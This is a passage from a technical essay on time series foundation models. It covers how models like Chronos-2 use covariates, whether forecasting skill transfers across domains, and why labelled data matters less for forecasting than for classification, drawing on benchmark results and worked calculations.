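Gains can be much larger when outside conditions drive the series. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on river flow in 1,582 German catchments, using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard hydrology score equal to 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the flow. The median score across catchments was 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 with weather data. A group of neural networks trained specifically on these rivers scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched it after fine-tuning. The task is a simulation, so the model apparently received the measured rainfall for the days it predicted, whereas a flood forecaster would have only a weather forecast.

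A covariate can also show the reason for a gap in the data. In one retail example, a shop closes for a long period. Without a covariate, Chronos-2 had no information about why sales were zero and gave a wide range for the following days. With a column showing when the shop was open, it kept the range narrow during the closure and forecast the recovery on the reopening day.

### When an indicator runs ahead

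Past-only covariates should be most useful when they lead the target, as upstream water levels lead downstream ones. SimpleTimeBench, the set of easy test series that Ghoroghchian, Stein and colleagues built for *Foundations without Fundamentals*, includes a version with a perfect leading indicator. The models receive 208 past values of a series and a covariate that is an exact copy of the series running 48 steps ahead. They must forecast the next 48 values of the series, which are the last 48 values of the covariate.

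Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto mostly failed to use the covariate. On random walks, where each step up or down is pure chance, Chronos-2's error relative to repeating the last value went from 1.02 without the covariate to 0.98 with it. Copying the covariate would have given an error of 0. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues instead gave Chronos-2 the future values as a covariate known in advance, with no time shift, it forecast almost perfectly. The weakness is therefore in finding the delay between the two series.

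This is surprising, because Ansari and colleagues included delayed relationships in Chronos-2's synthetic training data. Group attention may be part of the reason. It connects patches only at the same position in time, so the network has to move the indicator forward within its own row before passing it across. But this is a guess, and fine-tuning on series of this kind did cut Chronos-2's errors by 17% to 24%. Fine-tuning on every kind of series in the benchmark at once brought only small gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture but say longer training might overcome it.

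The same weakness appeared on real data. The Delaware River has two gauges 100 miles apart, and changes in water level take about 14 hours to travel between them. Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that trains in minutes on an ordinary processor. A second test, on Nvidia's share price, used future prices as an artificial leading indicator.

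| MASE | Without indicator | With indicator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River, DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24% |
| Delaware River, Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 6% |
| Nvidia share price, DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62% |
| Nvidia share price, Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6% |

Chronos-2 forecast better from past values alone, but on the river the two performed almost equally well once both had the indicator. The Nvidia test is unrealistic by design, but the failure is clearer there. The tests did not include TimesFM-3, so the newest covariate models may do better.

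A user who knows about the 14-hour delay can easily shift the upstream readings forward by that much. This turns them into a covariate known in advance, which is the kind Chronos-2 handles well. A forecaster who adds a column for last week's sales does much the same thing by hand.

### Prices the shop has never charged

Covariates also let a user ask what would happen under different plans. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WhatIf-Bench* with simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. They imposed known effects, so the correct response to any change is available. In each of the 37,665 tasks, one or more covariates change for a while in the history and the target responds. The model must then forecast the response to one more change. In half of the design, the new change repeats an earlier one, as when a shop reuses a discount, and in the other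 half it goes beyond anything in the history.

The table gives the reduction in error compared with repeating the last value:

| Model | Repeated change | New change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| TimesFM-3 | about 75% | about 42% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

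Every model did much worse on new changes than on repeated ones. A single earlier example was often enough for a repeated change, as the promotion calculation suggests it should be. New changes needed far more evidence, and Chronos-2's score on them rose from 6% with the fewest past events to 35% with the most. Changing several covariates at once made the task harder still. Claude's score on new changes fell from 75% with one covariate to 19% with five, below the 27% of the much smaller t0-gamma.

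XGBoost and linear regression are used here in their simplest form, with no tuning and no past values of the target, so a careful forecaster could do better with them than the table shows. But trees predict by averaging past cases, so they can't continue a price trend below the lowest price in their training data. The pretrained models were presumably trained on many shapes of response, which would explain why their lead over XGBoost is greatest on new changes.

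### Why covariates are hard to pretrain on

Sales series from two shops have much the same form, but their covariates may have nothing in common. One shop might record discounts and the other rainfall, and the same column of zeros and ones could mark a promotion, a holiday or a broken till. Most public series come with no covariates. In the real data used to train t0-alpha, covariates account for about a sixth of the values, and all of them are past-only.

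Developers have filled the gap with synthetic data. All of t0-alpha's training data for covariates known in advance was synthetic. One generator builds random networks of series that influence one another, and the other uses "hand-designed effect families", including closures, spikes, delayed responses and decoys that have no effect. The share of training samples from these two generators rose from 10% to 40%, on the theory that a model should learn to forecast a single series first. Ansari and colleagues likewise combined single synthetic series, either at the same moment or with delays. These models therefore learn about the effect of a promotion largely from programs, and what they learn depends on the designer's choices, as with other synthetic data.

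More real data would help only if it came with issue dates, which record when each value became known. An archive usually has the temperature on 12 March, but often not the forecast for that day that a shop could have read a week earlier. Suppose each extra degree adds 3 sales, and temperature varies around its normal level with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Temperature then contributes 3² × 5² = 225 to the mean squared error of a forecast based only on past sales. If the errors in the week-ahead temperature forecast have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, using that forecast removes 144 of this and leaves 3² × 3² = 81. A backtest, which replays past forecasts to measure their accuracy, removes the full 225 if it uses measured temperatures, so it overstates the benefit of the covariate by more than 50%. Training on measured weather would probably also make a network rely too heavily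 on weather forecasts.

Promotion data can leak future information in a less obvious way. If a manager starts a discount on Thursday afternoon because the morning was slow, the archive marks Thursday as a promotion day. A backtest that supplies this flag a week ahead also reveals that Thursday started badly. Economic statistics have a similar problem because agencies revise them months after the first release.

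A test described by The Forecasting Company properly limited the covariates to information available when each forecast was made. Macrocosm, a company that models the US power grid, used t0-beta to forecast hourly electricity prices in Texas from January 2024 to May 2026. It made each forecast at 9 a.m. the day before, with 21 covariates, including weather and power-station outages. The average error was $14.46 per megawatt-hour, compared with $23.57 for repeating the latest complete day's prices. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the covariates.

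### Text as a covariate

Some information relevant to a forecast isn't recorded as a variable in the data. A notice that the road outside a supermarket will close for repairs next week matters a great deal to bread sales. But if the road has never closed before, a forecasting model can't learn the effect from past sales, even if a variable for closures is added. A person would still expect fewer customers, and a language model might predict this too.

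*Context is Key*, a 2024 benchmark by Williams, Ashok and colleagues, pairs series with text that a forecaster needs to predict them well. Newer benchmarks such as Fidel-TS also combine numbers with text. Fair tests of this kind are hard to build because an article about a storm may have been written after the storm, and a language model may have read about the outcome in training even if the test text doesn't reveal it. An earlier paper, *Reimagining Time Series Foundation Models*, tried text descriptions and real timestamps as extra inputs and reports a benefit from the timestamps.

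Researchers disagree about whether language models should make numerical forecasts. Dai, Cai and colleagues think a language model should only read the news and turn it into a signal, and a separate forecaster should respond to that signal. WhatIf-Bench offers some evidence against this division of labour. The language models it tested received the numbers as text and made the forecasts themselves, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, 72.5%, compared with 64.5% for t0-gamma, the best pretrained forecaster. Letting Gemini reason for longer raised its score from 58.2% to 70.0%, so extra computing helped too. But Claude took about 270 seconds per series and t0-gamma took 0.04 seconds, so a retailer with 100,000 products could hardly use Claude for every one, though it might for a few important decisions.

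### Is choosing covariates hand-engineering?

The M5 winner's hand-designed features for past sales, such as rolling averages, added no information beyond the sales history. Pretrained networks now learn their own versions from raw values, much as image networks replaced SIFT. The winner's features for prices and promotions did add information, and the variance calculation shows that no network can reconstruct all of it from past sales. Supplying that information gives a model more data rather than a hand-designed representation of data it already has, so the need for it doesn't count against Sutton's argument.

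In practice, people who supply this information still engineer some features by hand. They shift the river gauge readings by 14 hours, and they add weekday columns for TabPFN-TS. The first TabPFN-TS paper, *The Tabular Foundation Model TabPFN Outperforms Specialized Time Series Forecasting Models*, calls adding such columns "simple feature engineering". A better-trained network could learn both steps, so this work should shrink if Sutton is right.

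Choosing which covariates to supply will be harder to automate. The general method would be to supply everything, from football fixtures to the weather in every nearby town, and let the network ignore what doesn't matter. The decoys in t0-alpha's training data are a step towards this. But when Ghoroghchian and colleagues added an unrelated series, Moirai and Toto got worse at forecasting a straight line. When histories are short, the data alone also can't distinguish useful covariates from those that correlate by chance. With 24 monthly sales figures, about 50 of 1,000 unrelated covariates will correlate with sales beyond ±0.4. Someone who knows that bread sales depend on holidays and not on the price of copper can discard most of those 50, and a software agent that searches for data would need the same knowledge.

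## Do different kinds of series share enough structure?

Training one network on many kinds of series makes sense only if what it learns from one, such as electricity demand, helps it forecast another, such as heartbeats or bread sales. Dai, Cai and colleagues, whose position paper also set out the blindness bound, think such series have too little in common. They call the search for a universal forecaster a category error because it mistakes a data format, the time series, for a kind of content.

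### Modalities and containers

One argument against shared structure starts by contrasting time series with images and language. An edge in a photograph obeys the same optics whether it outlines a cat or a car, and the word "apple" means a fruit or a company wherever it appears. A spike in a time series has no common meaning. In a share price it may come from a rush of orders, in a heart recording from the electrical activity of the muscle, and in a turbine's vibration from friction. If the readings from an industrial battery drop to zero and stay there, a sensor has probably come loose. In a shop's sales, the same numbers mean that the shop has closed for the night.

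On one account, images and language are modalities, while time series are a container. Formally, a series of d values is a point in a d-dimensional space. A modality is a part of that space with a non-trivial symmetry group, a set of transformations that preserve meaning, such as moving a cat in an image a few pixels to the left. A learner can treat all the shifted copies as one case, so it works in a smaller space. A container is the whole space, where no non-trivial transformation preserves meaning everywhere.

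A transformation is a symmetry of a mixed collection only if it is a symmetry of every domain in it:

G(all series) = G(weather) ∩ G(finance) ∩ G(heart recordings) ∩ …

Each added domain can only remove transformations from the set that all the domains share. Dai, Cai and colleagues argue, for example, that multiplying a series by a constant preserves the character of share returns but not of a heart recording, where wave height can be a sign of disease. With enough domains, only the transformation that does nothing is left. The learner then has to work in all d dimensions, and in the worst case the number of training examples it needs for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^d.

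### Symmetry and regularity

Images would barely count as a modality under this definition. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Treating all horizontally and vertically shifted copies as one case removes only two dimensions, and doing the same for rotations and changes of size or brightness removes a few more. Images are learnable mainly because real photographs are a tiny and highly structured fraction of all possible pixel grids. For instance, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, a statistical regularity that does not require exact symmetry.

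Time series have regularities of this kind too. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, the latest value explains about 90% of the variance of the next one (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 remains), whether the series measures river flow or server load. Some regularities also have a common cause. Electricity use, road traffic and web requests share daily and weekly cycles because people sleep at night and mostly work on weekdays.

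Dai, Cai and colleagues also argue that any sequence of numbers could come from some physical system, whereas a vision model can learn that an image of pure static is invalid. But an image of static is possible too, since anyone can photograph a television showing static. A network learns which inputs are likely, and a possible series can still be very unlikely.

The scaling example doesn't work for forecasting either, because the definition also allows transformations that change the right answer in a matching way. If a hospital converts a heart recording from millivolts to microvolts, every value becomes 1,000 times as large, and so does the correct forecast. A forecaster therefore mostly doesn't need to know the unit, although a doctor needs it to make a diagnosis. Pretrained models rely on this when they rescale the history and convert the forecast back to the original units.

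The bound on training examples describes the worst case, in which the best forecast could be any function of the history. For a history of 4,096 values and an error of one half, it requires 2^4096 examples, a number with 1,234 digits. The largest Toto 2.0 models trained on about 5 trillion values and forecast reasonably well, so real series must be far easier to forecast than the worst case.

### The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

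A natural reply to the category-error argument is that one large network can hold a different specialist for each domain, as mixture-of-experts models do, and choose between them. Dai, Cai and colleagues answer that the numbers often don't show which specialist to use. They take the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and offer two explanations:

- a share price that follows a random walk with upward drift, x(t+1) = x(t) + c + noise
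- a controlled system that settles at a set point S of 10, x(t+1) = αx(t) + (1 − α)S

The random walk will probably keep rising, with growing uncertainty, while the controlled system will level off near 10. A model that sees only the five numbers, they argue, has to forecast an average of these two incompatible futures.

The second formula can't produce this sequence, because it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap at each step, so the steps shrink. Going from 1 to 2 closes a ninth of the gap to 10, so the next values are 2.89, 3.68 and 4.38. A better example is a tank that gains one litre a minute until a valve closes at ten litres. Its volume goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and you can't tell from those numbers when the valve will close.

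The values still give some evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose the random walk has a drift of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each step is rounded to the nearest whole number. A single step comes out as exactly 1 about 38% of the time, and four in a row do so about 2% of the time. The tank produces a step of 1 every time, so the five values are nearly 50 times as likely under the tank explanation. After twenty such steps, the ratio is about 200 million to 1. If the noise is too small to notice, the two explanations give nearly the same forecast until the valve closes.

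There is also a general limit on how much a forecaster loses by not knowing the domain. Suppose it holds a correct model for each of K domains, gives them equal weight at first, and then weighs them by how well they have predicted so far. Score it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If P_j is the correct model for a series x, then

−log[(P_1(x) + … + P_K(x)) / K] ≤ −log P_j(x) + log K

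With 1,024 domains and logarithms to base 2, the extra loss is at most 10 bits for the entire series, or 0.01 bits per value over 1,000 values. Such a forecaster can use structure that only some domains have, and it stops averaging over many domains fairly quickly. Most of the loss comes when the history is short, as with a new product that has eight sales figures, and a label for what the series measures would help a lot there. The bound assumes that the network can store a good model of every domain, which depends on its size and training data.

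Real networks only partly do this. In Dai, Liu and colleagues' experiment, where two opposite rules shared the same last 96 values, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 got closer to the ideal forecast in all 36 test conditions when they received 2,048 values instead of 96, but both still fell well short of it.

### How much the spectrum concedes

Dai, Cai and colleagues describe a spectrum between container and modality. They support "Area-Specific Large Models" for domains that resemble each other, such as electricity load and traffic, and accept that a generic pretrained model helps when a series has almost no history.

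This is a large concession, because once electricity and traffic can share a model, only experiments can show whether hospital admissions can join them. The symmetry argument doesn't determine how much overlap is enough. The remaining claim is that a model for one area beats a universal model that also trained on unrelated areas. Testing this would take two networks of the same size, with the same training budget, and fresh data from the area.

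Their explanation for the universal models' success is partly wrong. They cite Yao and colleagues for the claim that scaling improves accuracy on familiar data while accuracy on unfamiliar data degrades. But Yao and colleagues found that doubling the training data helped more on data from new sources than on familiar data. The other explanation, leakage between training and test data, has better support.

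Two of the four researchers, Xilin Dai and Qiang Xu, are also first and last author on the Unified Scaling Law (Dai, Liu and colleagues), published eight months later. That paper averages results over six domains and finds "empirical support for pretraining larger models". The two positions are compatible, because a universal model could improve with size and still do worse than an area model of the same size. The scaling study doesn't compare the two kinds of model.

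The later results count against some of the earlier predictions, though. The position paper suggested, as an open hypothesis, that universal models degenerate into compute-heavy smoothing filters. A fixed filter would struggle to distinguish two rules that produced the same last 96 values, but the pretrained models could do so to some extent. The paper also expected small models trained on the series itself to win where long records exist. In the later tests, the average frozen pretrained model beat small models trained on long records, although the comparison was somewhat unfair to the small models.

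### Evidence on transfer

Short stretches of data show some evidence of shared structure. In *The Language of Time*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2025) cut series from many domains into 38,000 patches and used a clustering algorithm to sort the 16-value patches into 32 typical shapes. The shapes' frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, with the second most common shape appearing about half as often as the first and the third about a third as often. This suggests that a few shapes recur widely, but many kinds of data produce such frequencies. The result also doesn't answer the objection about spikes, which is about what happens after the shape.

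In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested three pretrained models, TimesFM, TiRex and the commercial TimeGPT, on four artificial datasets made of sine waves and one real dataset, the daily electricity use of a single home over two years. In two of the artificial datasets the waves combined into a regular cycle, and in the other two they didn't. TimesFM's mean absolute error at a horizon of 512 steps was 0.34 on one of the regular datasets and 3.5 on one of the irregular ones.

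They then fine-tuned TimesFM on the home's data and compared it with SAMFormer, a network with 49,500 parameters trained from scratch on the same data. TimesFM has about 10,000 times as many parameters. The errors below are for forecasts of 128 days from 128 days of history:

| Model | Trained on the home's data? | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | no | 3.78 |
| SAMFormer | yes, from scratch | 4.28 |
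| TimesFM | yes, fine-tuned | 4.49 |
| TimesFM | no | 4.63 |
| TimeGPT | no | 6.91 |

Karaouli and colleagues conclude that zero-shot accuracy is tied to the domains a model trained on, and that a small dedicated model can do better. Their results only weakly support this. SAMFormer beat the fine-tuned TimesFM by 5%, but TiRex, which had never seen the home's data, had a lower error than either, assuming all three were tested on the same days. The sine waves have no noise and one household's electricity use has plenty, so the much larger errors on the real data could come from noise as easily as from an unfamiliar domain. A seasonal naive score would help separate these explanations, but they don't report one. Two years of daily data also contain fewer than three non-overlapping 256-day stretches to train on, and a result from one home may not hold for others.

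Pretraining on mixed domains can make a model worse, an effect called negative transfer. In *DELPHYNE*, Ding, Mittal and Gopal (2025) trained one network on combinations of waves, another on series whose volatility comes in bursts, as in share prices, and a third on an even mix of the two. The mixed network did worse on each kind than the network trained only on that kind. On waves, its log loss was worse by 0.060 with 32 past values and by 0.029 with 128, as one would expect if part of the problem was identifying the kind of series. On the volatile series, the longer history hardly helped. The mixed network presumably also saw half as many examples of each kind, which may explain some of the gap.

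Their full-sized model showed a similar pattern. Adding financial data to its pretraining made its zero-shot forecasts of electricity-transformer data worse, but fine-tuning removed the difference. The effect was milder in *Unicorn* (2026), where pretraining on financial data alone gave little benefit on traffic and electricity after fine-tuning but did no harm. Adding the target dataset's own training data to the pretraining helped more.

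### Familiar domains

The best evidence that familiarity matters comes from Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*. They tested six pretrained models, four classical methods and three models trained on each dataset, using only observations from 2026. Pretrained models won five of the seven groups of series. On daily exchange rates, no method could be told apart from seasonal naive. The table shows how much lower the best pretrained model's MASE was than that of its rivals in the other six groups:

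| Group | Than the best classical method | Than the best of all seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 26% | 21% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 28% | 11% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 17% | 17% |
| Air quality, hourly | 13% | 1% |
| Weather, hourly | 12% | 5% |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 11% higher | 11% higher |

Neither seasonality nor noise explained the pattern, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi had expected some property of the series to do so. The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the data Google has described for TimesFM. To check whether page views simply suit pretrained models in general, the researchers ranked the six pretrained models against each other on the same series. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia and only 0.09 places better elsewhere.

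So testing on later dates prevents a model from having memorised the answers, but it doesn't make the domain unfamiliar. The effect is modest, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi say, and they measured it in one domain, with forecasts from one starting date. They also say all six models came out before January 2026, but Google released TimesFM-3 in August. The Wikipedia data Google lists for that model ends in 2023, so the later release probably made little difference to the test.

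Toto 2.0 is the main evidence that different kinds of series do share enough structure. Its pretraining data contained only server telemetry and synthetic series, yet Khwaja and colleagues report that its three largest models ranked ahead of IBM's PatchTST-FM on GIFT-Eval. PatchTST-FM had trained on public archives and was the best outside model on the benchmark at the time. However, Toto's designers tuned it on GIFT-Eval's validation data. TabPFN-TS is a more extreme case because its network trained only on synthetic tables.

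These results are consistent if much of forecasting skill applies to many kinds of series. A network can learn to continue trends and cycles, and to discount noise, from server data or synthetic series. But it needs page-view data to learn how page views typically change after a celebrity dies. On this reading, universal pretraining works, but a company whose data resembles nothing in the training set should see smaller gains than the leaderboards show.

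### Weather

Weather is close to what Dai, Cai and colleagues would call a modality. Air obeys the same equations of motion, heat and moisture everywhere, and the data are dense. The European weather centre's ERA5 archive combines past observations with a physics model to give hourly conditions on a global grid since 1940. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of that archive. Each time step has 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or roughly 236 million numbers. GraphCast has only about 37 million parameters, but it was more accurate than the centre's physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

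Google DeepMind's newer cyclone model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, also learned from records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that it gives up to an extra day of warning, meaning that its three-day forecasts are on average about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model predicts a storm's track and intensity up to 15 days ahead (Washenko, 2026, *Google open-sources an AI model*). Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, up to early September, it predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and about equalled them on intensity. One season has a limited number of storms, but the model also beat the official track forecasts in 2025. The company's latest global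 model produces a new forecast every hour (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext 3*).

These results show that large learned models can beat carefully built physics simulations at forecasting, much as Sutton would expect. But the learned models still depend on physics, because the archive they learn from is partly the output of a physics model.

The success of weather models carries over poorly to sales because a weather model receives most of what determines the outcome. Tomorrow's rain in Paris depends on air already over the Atlantic, which satellites and weather stations measure today. But nobody measures a rival's unannounced discount or what thousands of people feel like eating, and bread sales depend on both. A model trained on more shops would still lack this information, so the error floor for history-only forecasts would remain.

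Examples are also easier to reuse in weather forecasting. A cyclone in the Pacific follows the same physics as one in the Atlantic, and the model's input includes the local conditions that differ. A discount in one shop is a weaker guide to a discount in another, because the customers and competitors differ and the data seldom describe them.

Prices have a further problem, because forecasts change them. If traders trusted a forecast that a $100 share would reach $105 tomorrow, they would buy it today until the price was close to $105, leaving little of the predicted rise for tomorrow. Forecasts don't affect storms, but they affect sales to some extent, since a shop that expects to sell 20 loaves and bakes 20 can't sell 30.

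Other domains are closer to weather. Server telemetry comes from similar machines running similar software, and sensors on a power grid or a river record physical processes densely. Better weather forecasts also help directly as covariates in forecasts of heating demand or wind power.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test on hourly weather series shows how much forecast accuracy depends on the input. The series come from ERA5, the archive GraphCast was trained on, but the pretrained forecasters received only the past values of each series. The best of them beat a small network trained on those series by just 5%. A forecaster given only one town's temperature record has no data on a front approaching from the next country.

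## Labelled data: why it matters less for forecasting than for classification

A label is a person's statement of what a piece of data shows, such as "cat" for a photograph or "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm) for a heart recording. Training a forecaster takes no labels, because the next value in the series is the right answer. A shop's 730 daily sales figures provide 729 training examples, each pairing the sales so far with the next day's figure. Learning to fill in missing values needs no labels either, since a program can hide known values and check a network's guesses against them.

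*A Survey of Time Series Foundation Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists two other common tasks, classification and anomaly detection. These usually do need people to label the data. Classification assigns a whole series to a category, such as a healthy or a diseased heart rhythm. Anomaly detection looks for stretches where something has gone wrong. A jump from 100 to 5,000 web requests could come from an attack or from a successful advertisement, and someone who knows which has to label it. Testing an anomaly detector also takes people, because a shop can't score a set of alarms until someone has investigated them, whereas it can score a forecast by waiting a day.

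### ImageNet and the price of a label

Fei-Fei Li's research group began building ImageNet in 2007. They collected pictures with search engines and paid nearly 50,000 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, to confirm what the pictures showed. The full collection reached about 14 million images, of which the 2012 contest used 1.2 million in 1,000 categories. The features that networks learned from these labels also worked on other problems, so for years researchers classifying X-rays or satellite pictures started from a network trained on ImageNet and needed far fewer labels of their own.

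Labelling photographs on this scale was feasible because almost anyone can recognise a cat in a second or two. Three people spending two seconds each on 1.2 million photographs would take 2,000 hours in total, or about a year of one person's work. A cardiologist spending one minute on each of 1.2 million heart recordings would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years. Ye and colleagues add that patient privacy restricts who may see such recordings.

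Some time series are impossible to label after they are recorded. Nobody can reliably tell from last March's heart rate and step counts whether the person wearing the watch was depressed. An engineer can learn little from a vibration trace without knowing which machine it came from.

Hospitals, though, produce labels as a by-product of diagnosing patients, and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is a very common test. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) cites one model trained on 13.3 million ECGs with 1,172 kinds of label. That is eleven times as many labelled examples as the ImageNet contest had, so ECGs are a good test of whether labels are what time series lack.

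### The archives

Most research on classifying time series uses two public archives, UCR and UEA. Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) built a third, *MONSTER*, because they thought the datasets in the first two were too small.

| Collection | Datasets | Series per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| UCR | 142, with one variable | median of 217 for training |
| UEA | 30, with several variables | median of 255 |
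| MONSTER | 29 | 10,299 to 59,268,823 |

A dataset of 217 examples in ten categories has an average of about 22 per category, which is very few for a network with millions of parameters.

Most of MONSTER's largest datasets took little work to label. One has 1.5 million days of hourly traffic counts, labelled by day of the week, which the calendar supplies. Another has 30,000 recordings of spoken digits, labelled in advance because the speakers knew which digit to say. The largest has 59 million series of satellite readings of French farmland. Each series is one pixel, but the original labels describe about 190,000 plots of land, so an average plot contributes roughly 300 nearly identical examples. The number of independent labels is therefore much closer to 190,000 than to 59 million.

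### Random convolutions and fixed features

With so few labels, the most successful methods don't learn features from them. ROCKET, which Angus Dempster and colleagues published in 2020, computes its features with 10,000 random kernels. Each kernel is a short list of weights that slides along the series. At every position, ROCKET multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the results.

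The kernel (−1, 2, −1), chosen by hand to keep the numbers simple, gives −4, 8, −4 on the series 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, which has a spike. It gives −4, 4, 0 on 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, which has a step, and only zeros on a steady rise. ROCKET keeps two numbers per kernel, the largest output and the share of outputs above zero. The largest outputs here are 8, 4 and 0, so this kernel alone separates the three shapes. Most random kernels are less useful, but among 10,000 some will respond to whatever distinguishes the categories.

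A linear classifier then learns one weight for each of the 20,000 features, or one set of weights per category. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, keeps it from overfitting the 217 examples. Only this last step uses the labels. Hydra, a successor, arranges random kernels in groups and counts how often each kernel is the best match in its group.

Other methods use features that people designed. Carl Lubba and colleagues built catch22 in 2019 by starting from 4,791 published ways of summarising a series and keeping 22 that classified well and didn't duplicate one another. One of them is the longest run of values above the average. Using only the 22 made the computation about 1,000 times faster and lowered average accuracy by about 7%. Quant, a more recent method, repeatedly cuts the series in half and records the quantiles of each piece, and a set of decision trees then classifies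 the series from those quantiles.

catch22 is close to what SIFT was for images, since it fixes in advance what a person thought worth measuring. ROCKET fits Sutton's essay better than it may seem to, because its kernels contain almost no knowledge of the problem. It replaces knowledge with a large amount of cheap computation, though it doesn't learn features and so can't improve them when more data arrives.

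Dempster and colleagues explain the success of such methods through bias and variance. A flexible network can fit almost any pattern, so with few examples its answers depend heavily on which examples it gets. A rigid method varies less but can miss patterns it has no features for. On the satellite data, they compared a network with random kernels to a slightly deeper one that learned its kernels. The network with random kernels made fewer errors on small training sets and more on large ones. They argue that time series classification has not had its "ImageNet moment" because the archives are too small to train flexible models well, and they think it is unclear whether the field has learned the bitter lesson.

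Their own first results on MONSTER, where data is plentiful, are less clear-cut than this argument suggests. The table shows the average share of series that each method misclassified:

| Method | Type | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quant | fixed features | 18.8% | 20 hours, ordinary processor |
| ConvTran | neural network | 19.5% | 5 days, graphics chip |
| H-InceptionTime | five neural networks | 19.7% | 6 days, graphics chip |
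| Hydra | random convolutions | 22.7% | 48 minutes, graphics chip |
| FCN | simple neural network | 28.8% | 2.5 days, graphics chip |

ConvTran and H-InceptionTime each beat Quant on slightly more than half the datasets, but Quant had the lowest average error, and the differences among the three could easily be chance. Hydra did worse, as expected from the argument about variance. But ConvTran never had more than half a million parameters, and none of the networks was pretrained, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of scale.

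### How many labels pretraining saves

Pretraining without labels, or self-supervised learning, offers a way around the shortage. A network first learns from unlabelled recordings, for example by reconstructing hidden parts, and a few labelled examples then teach it the categories. Google tested this in 2024 on data from its smartwatches. Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models*, collected up to 40 million hours from 165,000 people, hid 80% of each five-hour window and trained networks to fill it in. They then fine-tuned one network to recognise eight activities, such as running and swimming, and compared its accuracy with that of the same network trained from scratch:

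| Labelled examples | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per activity | 10.3% | 19.4% |
| 10 per activity | 16.4% | 30.1% |
| 20 per activity | 18.5% | 51.2% |
| All 14,372 | 53.2% | 68.5% |

With 160 labelled examples, the pretrained network came within two points of the unpretrained one trained on all 14,372. This 90-fold reduction in labels overstates the benefit of pretraining. About 40% of the test examples were walks, so a program that always answered "walking" would have beaten both networks at 5 and 10 examples. The unpretrained network, with 110 million parameters, was also a poor choice for 14,372 examples, and ROCKET would have been a fairer baseline.

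Extra data stopped helping at around 10 million hours, and the 40-million-hour run was no better than the 6.6-million-hour one. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's next attempt, SensorFM, which was trained on about 2 billion hours of data from five million people. (The paper also gives the total as a trillion minutes, which is about eight times as much.) Results improved nearly linearly as the network and the data grew together, with no sign of a plateau. With a simple linear classifier on top, SensorFM beat models trained on hand-engineered features on 34 of 35 health tasks.

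SensorFM is the clearest case so far of learned features replacing engineered ones on sensor data, but two details weaken it. Its inputs are one-minute summaries of the watch's sensor data, because raw recordings take up too much storage and battery, so much of the engineering happens before the network starts. It also beat a model given only demographic facts about each person on 24 of 30 tasks, but on the other six that model did at least as well. Some of the targets were risk scores that doctors calculate partly from demographics. The team still describes the small number of good labels as a bottleneck.

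Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, put labels into a scaling law. They trained over a hundred networks called Aether on recordings from intensive care and tested them on eight tasks, including predicting sepsis and death. Their measure is ranking error, the chance that a patient without the condition gets a higher risk score than a patient with it. The fitted formula is

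error = 1 / (2 + P^0.296 / (A × N^−0.513 + B × D^−0.050))

With no labelled patients, the error is one half, the same as guessing. To reach an error of 0.32, a network with 720 million parameters needs 4,986 labelled patients after 120,000 hours of pretraining and 1,949 after 36.3 million hours, which is 61% fewer. With 4.8 million hours of pretraining, growing the network from 20 million to 720 million parameters reduces the number of labelled patients needed by 27%.

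Both figures come from the formula, and the longest reported run for checking it, at 36.3 million hours, used the smallest network. Only 398,204 hours of recordings were available, so that run went through them about 90 times. The formula also makes labels the most valuable of the three inputs. Starting from 1,949 patients and 36.3 million hours, it predicts that doubling the patients cuts the error by about 8%, while doubling the pretraining cuts it by about 1%.

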